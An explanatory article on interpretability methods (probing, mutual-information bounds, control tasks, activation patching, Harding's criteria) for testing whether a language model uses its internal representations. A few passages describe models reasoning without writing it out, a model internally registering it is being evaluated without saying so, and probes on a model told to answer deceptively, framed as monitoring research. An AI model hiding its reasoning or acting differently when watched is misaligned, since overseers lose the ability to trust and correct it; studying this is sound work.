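# How to test whether a language model's internal representations are used in its outputs

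## How a language model computes, and how it is trained

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. To calculate these probabilities, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that some of these numbers correlate with things outside the model, such as the positions of cities on a map or whether a sentence is true. Correlation alone does not show that the model uses those numbers to produce its output. To test that, researchers need separate experiments, most of which change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output.

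Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and saved the numbers that each model had computed by the end of each name. They then trained a probe, a small regression separate from the model, to predict latitude and longitude from the saved numbers. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it was not trained on (an R² of 0.911). The same model can also complete a sentence that asks for a city's country, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses latitude to do so.

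A language model may well not use latitude to name a city's country, even if a probe can predict the city's latitude from the model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how such a probe could succeed even if the model doesn't represent latitude. Suppose the model has only a yes-or-no marker for each country. A probe could multiply each marker by that country's latitude and add up the results, which would put every French city at the centre of France and every Kenyan city at the centre of Kenya. The resulting world map would be decent, but its geography would come from the probe's training data. The model might also represent latitude but name the country from a separate stored association. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the probe's R², but they might be able to with an experiment that treats latitude and country separately. *RAVEL* (2024), a dataset for evaluating interpretability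 methods, has some prompts that ask for a city's country and others that ask for its latitude, so a researcher can change one thing inside the model and check which answers change.

### From text to probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", and for simplicity each of its four words can count as one token. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. The list of numbers at a given layer and token position is called an activation. An activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

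A layer does not replace the activation it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the activations at each position as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the sum, by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it, by adding its own result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as an equation, here without a rescaling step that they also leave out:

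activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. A probe for latitude at layer 50 can therefore pick up information that earlier layers added, even if no later layer uses it.

Attention carries information between positions. A layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the example, "Orleans" on its own could mean the French city, at 48 degrees north. The activation at "Orleans" can correspond to the city in Louisiana, at 30 degrees north, only after attention brings in information from "New".

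The model, however, predicts the next word from the final activation at the last token, "in". Information from earlier tokens can affect the prediction only if attention heads carry it to that position. Gurnee and Tegmark took their activations from the last token of the place name, so their probe could find a latitude that never reaches "in" and therefore doesn't affect the next word.

The second part of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the activation into a list that is typically four times as long, whose entries are the neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, such as setting negative values to zero, and converts the result back to the size of the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform information already at a position or retrieve stored facts.

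After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, each token has its own column in a fixed table called the unembedding matrix. The model multiplies the final activation by that column, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total of all the results, so that the final values are positive and sum to 1.

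Suppose the vocabulary had just three words, with logits of 6 for "Louisiana", 4 for "France" and 0 for "banana". The exponentials are about 403, 55 and 1, so the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. If an experimenter then changed the final activation in a way that raised the logit of "France" by 2 and left the others unchanged, "Louisiana" and "France" would each have a probability of just under 50%. A smaller increase would leave "Louisiana" the most likely word but still change the probabilities, so it helps to measure the whole output distribution and not only the most likely word.

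### Directions, and the limits of full access

If an activation had only two numbers, each city would be a point on a sheet of paper. Oslo might be at (3, 4) and Nairobi, which is almost on the equator, at (4, −3). The first number doesn't increase with latitude, since Nairobi's is larger. But a city's position along an arrow from the origin through (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second, which gives 5 for Oslo and 0 for Nairobi. If other cities also fall in order of latitude along this arrow, at about 12 degrees per unit, the arrow marks a direction for latitude.

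A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property appears to vary. Training a linear probe amounts to looking for such a line in thousands of dimensions. The line may track a different property, though, since it might order the cities about as well by average temperature, from warm to cold.

We measure along directions rather than reading the numbers one at a time because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the individual axes of the residual stream have no special status. If we turn the sheet of paper until the arrow lies along the horizontal axis, Oslo moves to (5, 0) and Nairobi to (0, −5). If we also rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. The rotation changes the first number in the stream but not the distance along the arrow, so the first number has no fixed meaning.

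Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons provide a fixed set of axes for describing the activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which led researchers to look for better units, often with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations in terms of a larger set of directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, so it can be worth testing single neurons too. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to the idea that concepts correspond to directions, and treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

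Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can see every weight and activation in a language model, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a human brain. But researchers have no record of what the numbers represent, because developers choose only the training procedure, which produces the weights without labeling them. A researcher can establish that a direction correlates with latitude, but latitude also correlates with country, climate and language. The activation looks the same whichever of these the later layers respond to.

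Distances between a model's internal states might mirror distances between real cities, which would be a structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a correspondence makes the states represent the cities only if it also plays an appropriate role. The latitude direction is only a candidate representation until someone shows that the model uses it.

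### Pretraining

The weights come from training, and the first and usually longest phase is pretraining. A training program feeds the model stretches of existing text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. The quantity that it tries to reduce is the loss. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on tuning, builds the loss for a whole text out of one term per position:

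loss at one position = −log P(actual next token, given all earlier tokens)

The average loss per token is the mean of this loss over all positions in the training text. In the three-word example, if the text continues with "Louisiana", the loss at that position is −ln 0.879, or 0.13. If it continues with "France", the loss is 2.13, and with "banana" it is 6.13. These are 2 and 6 higher than the loss for "Louisiana", which matches the gaps between the logits. The loss would be zero only if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1.

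Pretraining can favour any internal structure that makes the next token easier to predict. This formula has no term for latitude or truth. The model's predictions are scored only against the text, which matters when deciding what counts as success for such a model.

Experiments can also use the loss to measure how changing a model affects its predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights lay close to the direction their probe had found, and set one such "space neuron" in the smallest Llama-2 model to zero. They checked which tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles became harder to predict. In a sentence about Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, which means the probability of that word fell to about a seventh of its previous value (e^−1.97 ≈ 0.14).

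This is some evidence that the model uses the neuron for geography, but it does not settle whether the model uses it for latitude. The Etna sentence is first in a list of the ten contexts where the loss rose most, but the list also includes a digit in a year from a passage about a Portuguese footballer. A neuron that helps predict "Europe" could also just as easily represent the continent rather than latitude.

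### Tuning on human preferences

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what people want from it. In an example from The RLHF Book, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B received the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with loosely related fragments about other politicians, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of Bush's presidency and stopped.

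Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to get from the first kind of behaviour to the second. It usually starts from a model that has already had some training on example answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt by sampling from its output distribution, and people mark which answer they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The standard rule for turning scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

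P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that people will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the choice people made, so it has the same form as the pretraining loss, with a human choice in place of the next token. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF, this step used 33,000 prompts.

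In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights towards answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the tuned model for drifting away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the tuned model's answers. Each answer's probability under the tuned model is divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero if the two models agree exactly. The developer sets β, which controls how strongly the term penalizes drift.

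Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer half the time and a warm one half the time, the reward model scores them 1 and 2, and β is 1. The unchanged model earns an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. Always giving the warm answer raises the reward to 2 but incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, which leaves 1.31. The best policy gives the warm answer about 73% of the time, for a total of 1.62. Developers accept a lower reward in exchange for staying closer to the starting model because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximize its scores ends up exploiting its mistakes.

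Other methods use different data. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, sorts them by whether the model learns from demonstrations, preferences or rewards.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and trains the model to predict the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually leaves out the tokens of the prompt.

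Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF, but without training a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measuring both against the starting model's probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems where such a check exists.

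Current models generally combine several of these training methods. The Tülu 3 recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, followed by training on about a million preference pairs and then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained its R1 model in four stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning, and the second was large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The third was more supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples, and the fourth was reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with reward models. A researcher testing whether R1 uses latitude to name a country is therefore examining weights shaped by imitation, automatic checks and learned preferences.

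## Information that can be read from a model's activations

A property is decodable from a model's activations if a probe can predict the property better with them than without them, on inputs outside the probe's training data. Whether a property is decodable depends on the probe, because a small neural network can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of this kind also has to name the model, layer, dataset and exact property.

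A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on exactly which property it is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a piece was black or white, but reached 99% at predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Either property can be worked out from the other and whose turn it is, but the conversion is nonlinear, so a linear probe cannot perform it. A poor score may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong property.

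### Training a probe and interpreting its loss

To train a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through the model, saves the activation at one layer and token position for each, and pairs it with the correct value of the property. The model's weights stay fixed. For latitude, Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which picks the probe weights that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights. For a property with categories, such as part of speech, the probe usually multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a softmax to get a probability for each category. Training then lowers the cross-entropy, the same average loss as in pretraining but with the correct category in place of the next token. The researcher scores the probe on held-out inputs because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples.

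The held-out cross-entropy also gives an estimate of how much information the activation contains about the property. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor that sees the activation. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, relate it to the probe's loss:

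probe's cross-entropy = H(T | R) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ probe's probabilities)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(T | R). Subtracting it from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − probe's cross-entropy

Suppose half the cities in a dataset lie north of the equator and half lie south, so H(T) is 1 bit. A probe that always assigns 90% probability to the correct hemisphere has a cross-entropy of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The activation then contains at least 0.85 bits of information about the hemisphere, apart from sampling error in a finite test set. A bad probe doesn't set an upper limit on the information. If its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the lower bound is zero, but a better probe might still recover almost the whole bit.

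Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. But they also point out that, by this measure, a model's activations can't contain more information about a property than the text does, because the model computes them from the text.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version because mutual information ignores how hard the topic is to extract. The paper's own measure counts only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. This seems more relevant to whether the model uses the information, since the model's later layers can also perform only limited computations on an activation, though those computations may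 differ from the probe's.

### Memorised words and correlated properties

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can tag them by recognising each word and applying the label it learned in training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map the embedding of "walk" to "verb". Such a probe has learned the task itself, so its score is little evidence that the model works out a word's grammatical role from the sentence.

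Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how accurate a probe can become by memorising. Their control task gives each word the same random tag in every sentence, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

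Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity of 26.0. The first probe's accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

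Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Half of the control task is recognising the word, and the activation may make that easy.

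Another remedy is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach a good score. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block in fewer bits, and both sides then retrain the probe on everything sent so far.

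If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message encoding the labels is short. If the probe has to memorise each word's label, the message stays long. On one layer of ELMo, a probe's accuracy was fairly close on real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the message was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones.

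Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, measures what an activation adds to a simpler source of information. The researcher trains one probe on the simpler source and the activation, trains another on the simpler source with zeros in place of the activation, and calculates the difference in their performance. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, an ordinary comparison suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Giving both probes the word's initial embedding as well showed that only the information already available from the embedding fades, while the rest lasts into deeper layers. A researcher studying latitude could give both probes the city's country. If the activation still improved the prediction, it would have to contain information about where in the country the city lies.

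Testing whether a probe relies on a correlated property requires a control designed for that property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' scores, but other correlated properties that vary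 among activations at the same position might.

All of these controls concern the link between the activation and the property. A probe could pass all of them at a position the model never reads from.

### Structural correspondence

Some researchers have looked inside the model for a whole structure instead of a single property. They look for a structural correspondence, which is a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside the model. Orange looks more like red than like blue, so a correspondence for colour might put the activation for "orange" closer to the one for "red" than to the one for "blue". Abdou and colleagues looked for such a correspondence in their 2021 case study of colour, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Gurnee and Tegmark cite it as earlier evidence that language models have internal states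 that reflect the structure of perception.

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to read geographic locations and dates from the activations of Llama-2 models. In the largest model, a linear probe explained about 84% of the variation in the death years of historical figures. A more flexible probe with 256 neurons did hardly better on places or dates, which suggests that the information is available along directions in activation space.

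Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the probe itself had supplied the geography from yes-or-no markers for each country. They left every place in one country out of the probe's training data and checked where the probe put those places. For each place, the error is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to that place's true location than its own predicted location is, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from training. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no markers for regions that cross country borders could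 produce the same result.

Structural correspondences are easy to find, because with enough freedom in the mapping almost any structure matches almost any other. For example, someone could pair any 100 distinct activations with any 100 cities, in any order, and define the "distance" between two activations as the distance between their cities. The activations would then match the map perfectly, but the match would reveal nothing about the model.

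Restricting a probe to linear maps doesn't prevent it from fitting arbitrary coordinates. For example, the largest Llama-2 model produces activations of 8,192 numbers each. If a researcher collects these activations for 500 cities and none is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map will send all 500 to their exact coordinates, and another will send them to the same coordinates in shuffled order. Testing on held-out cities exposes such a fit, because a map that has only memorised 500 points is unlikely to place a new city correctly. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are stronger than a match on the fitted data alone because their probes passed this test, using far more places than the probe had weights.

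A match between a model's activations and something outside the model may hold on held-out data and still have little to do with how the model produces its output. The same activations can correspond to more than one thing, such as latitude and temperature. The structure may also already exist in the training text. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier researchers recovered the approximate relative positions of cities from simple statistics on which words occur together. A model that learns those statistics could form a rough map as a by-product.

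### Measuring decodability and causal effect together

A more direct approach is to both probe and change the same activations, then compare the results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) did this with a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid until it made no errors on test images. The model has an extra position, called the CLS token, that gathers information from the patches for the final answer.

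Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from single positions at each layer. They also used activation patching, which means they copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the model's answer changed. One test used an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed. They copied the middle-layer activation at the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though that part of the image looked the same in both. Yet the probes could not read the count accurately from such activations.

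The pattern reversed in the final layers. Probes read the count from patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying these activations no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention had stopped carrying information from the patches to the CLS token by then. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token, with about 90% accuracy, several layers before copying that token's activations affected the answer.

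The final-layer result is a clear case of information that can be decoded but has no causal effect. The middle-layer result is harder to interpret, because a nonlinear probe or a probe for another property might have scored much better. In images with three or four shapes, copying activations often moved the answer only part of the way to the source image's count. The middle layers may contain a rougher quantity that later layers turn into a count.

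Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties, such as part of speech, through the pretraining of two Pythia models. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained probes and calculated how sensitive the next-token loss was to changes along the probes' directions, compared with directions from control tasks. This sensitivity first peaked before the steepest rise in the probes' selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The loss can therefore depend on a direction before a probe can predict the property well from it. But these sensitivities are gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, so they are weaker evidence than measuring the output after changing the activations would provide.

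The opposite case, in which a probe reads a property well from directions that have little effect, is better documented in language models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied four models and five domains, including places, people and organisms. For each parent category, such as "part of France", they derived a direction from its members' activations. They measured decodability by checking whether the activation for a name like "Paris" lined up best with the direction for its correct parent. They measured causal effect by subtracting the "France" direction, adding the "Germany" direction, and checking whether the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". They used only facts the models already answered correctly, and tested on branches of each hierarchy left out of training.

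For organisms, decodability was high in every model, but the causal effect varied widely:

| Model | Correct parent decoded | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

The interventions' success depended on the direction of the change, not only its size. Across all domains in Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues succeeded 56% of the time with their own directions and 0.14% of the time with random directions of the same length. When they derived the mapping in one domain and applied it in another, decoding often still worked, but the interventions succeeded much less often. The low success rate for Qwen3 14B doesn't prove that the model doesn't use these directions, because an intervention that raised the new parent's probability, but not above the old parent's, would count as a failure.

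A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the output with parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although this is well above the 0.61 expected by chance.

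Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random groups changed about 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

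This is good evidence that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter, but the size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared group changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only group changed 8.5%. The ranking by direction also ignores how active a feature is. Choosing 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score raised the share of changed answers to 17.6%, so the probe helped somewhat to find features that affect the output. Removing the shared features did not make the model more truthful. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

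### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Some newer tools instead translate activations into words, and could be useful for monitoring. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may no longer be enough to catch unwanted behaviour.

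Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented that it was being evaluated when its output did not mention this.

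The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or for mentioning what the model uses. A detail can help reconstruct an activation even if no later layer uses it. For example, a description might correctly state that a city lies at 30 degrees north while the model names the city's country from a separate stored association. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

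Another tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the model's Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in a later result changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the lens to find concepts that a model is poised to put into words, and also intervened on what they found. The lens averages its Jacobians over many token positions, so a concept it reads from an activation may usually affect what the model writes but not the current answer. Some of its readings are also wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy groups of activations and filters out spurious words.

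Natural language autoencoders allow a more direct test because they can also turn text into activations. A researcher could change "30 degrees north" to "48 degrees north" in a description, convert the edited description into an activation, and insert it into the model's run. To isolate the effect of the edit, the researcher would compare the output with that of a second run that used the activation reconstructed from the unedited description. If the model's answer about latitude changed but its answer about the country did not, that would be some evidence that the model names the country without using latitude.

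## What it means for a model to use a representation

Before a researcher edits the latitude in an activation, it helps to decide what result would show that the model uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses this problem using a model trained on Othello moves. A probe can read the state of the board from this model's activations, but it might be recovering only the list of moves so far and working out the board from rules the probe learned in its own training. The model might have no internal record of the board.

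One way to test whether a model uses a representation is to change an activation by hand. Suppose a model predicts moves in a board game and, to oversimplify, the first number in an activation is 1 if a certain square is black, 0 if it is empty and −1 if it is white. A researcher could give the model a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and check whether its predicted moves change to suit the altered board. If they do, that is strong evidence that the model uses this number to keep track of the square.

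In a real model, information about a square is usually spread over many numbers, and the same numbers carry information about other things. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines use in a way that allows for this.

### Harding's three criteria

People in machine learning often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding proposes a narrower sense, in which a representation helps to explain what the model does. If the model had not represented the property, it would have failed at the task. Her main example is BERT, a 2018 language model, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this explanation, we first need to say what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's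 part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

Harding proposes that a model's activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, because philosophers who accept something like them still disagree about the details.

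A low probe loss on held-out inputs is enough to meet the information criterion, because it sets a lower bound on the mutual information. But mutual information is a property of all the activations the model produces across many inputs. A single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. This complicates the use criterion, because an experimenter intervenes on one activation at a time and has to know how the model decodes it.

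### Removing one property from an activation

To define use, Harding splits the model in two at a chosen layer and token position. The upstream part takes an input s and produces the activation h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into the output. This is the simplest case, since in a language model some information can also reach the output through other token positions. The task consists of a set of inputs and a success measure, such as a loss, that ranks outputs.

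The model uses the information that h(s) carries about a property Z if the output would get worse on the success measure when someone reduced that information, as the downstream part decodes it, and left h(s) otherwise unchanged.

Harding sees two difficulties in turning this into an experiment. One is that nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the information. A researcher can list every multiplication it performs, but the list does not show how it handles something like grammatical number, that is, whether a noun is singular or plural. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins. The researcher considers every probe that predicts Z well and is a plausible model of how the downstream part could decode it. An intervention a, which turns one activation into another, meets the ablation condition if every such probe g becomes less certain:

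H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

H is the entropy of the probe's label probabilities. If the probe gives 99% to "singular" and 1% to "plural", H is about 0.08 bits. If the intervention changes these probabilities to 50% each, H rises to 1 bit. H depends only on how certain the probe is, so the condition applies equally when the probe predicts the wrong label.

The condition covers every plausible probe because a model can store the same information in two places. Suppose the first and second numbers in an activation are both 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The researcher's probe reads the first number, and the downstream part reads the second. Setting the first number to zero reduces the probe to chance accuracy but has no effect on the output, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use grammatical number. A second probe trained on the second number would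 have revealed the mistake.

Harding suggests two constraints on which probes are plausible, both open to revision. The probes should be linear, since there is some evidence that models decode information linearly, and no smaller probe of the same type should do as well. She also uses the work on control tasks to narrow the set. If the downstream part of the model doesn't work by memorising a label for each word, a probe that can do so is a poor stand-in for it. But she regards the full list of constraints as an open problem. A researcher can train several probes and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones, though there is some risk that the model decodes the property in a way that none of them does.

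The other difficulty is that one activation carries information about many properties. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", for which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information about grammatical number, and BERT then gives the two verbs about equal probability. BERT may have been using grammatical number to choose the verb, but it could also have lost its preference because the intervention scrambled the information about which noun is the subject.

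Harding therefore adds a control condition. For every other property Y, and every plausible probe g_Y for it, the probe's predictions should stay almost the same:

KL(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

Researchers cannot check every other property, so Harding advises controlling for those that appear in rival explanations, which is practical because probes take little compute to train. Harding also advises keeping the change to the activation small. Researchers can also compare the side effects with those of random changes of the same size, or use only inputs that have one of two correlated properties but not the other.

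Sometimes a researcher will find no way to change one property in an activation, such as latitude, without also changing another, such as temperature. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact of the matter about which of the two the activation represents. A better probe would not resolve this, because the ambiguity would come from the model and its training data.

### When a worse output counts as evidence

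Even a clean intervention can make the output worse for the wrong reason, so Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way". In an example she takes from a referee, a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model can no longer choose between singular and plural, which is the expected effect. When the text continues with "is", the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.69.

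Suppose the intervention instead left the model with 99% for "was" and 1% for "were". The probability of "is" would be close to zero, so the loss on "is" would rise much further than in the first case. But this wouldn't be evidence that the model had been using grammatical number, because it still predicts the singular form and only the tense has changed. A large drop in performance can therefore be weaker evidence that the model uses a representation than a small drop.

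The researcher also has to say in advance for which inputs the model's output should get worse. Grammatical number makes no difference to the next word after "The man with the children waved at", so removing it there should do little harm. If the output gets worse anyway, the intervention probably failed the control condition.

To test for misrepresentation, Harding reverses the procedure. The researcher takes inputs on which the model fails and changes the activation so that every plausible probe's output moves closer to the correct label. If the correct label is certain, the distance to it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives it. Raising a probe's probability that "waltzes" is a noun from 20% to 90% would lower this distance from 1.61 to 0.11. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, and other properties have stayed the same, it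 made its mistake because it misrepresented the word.

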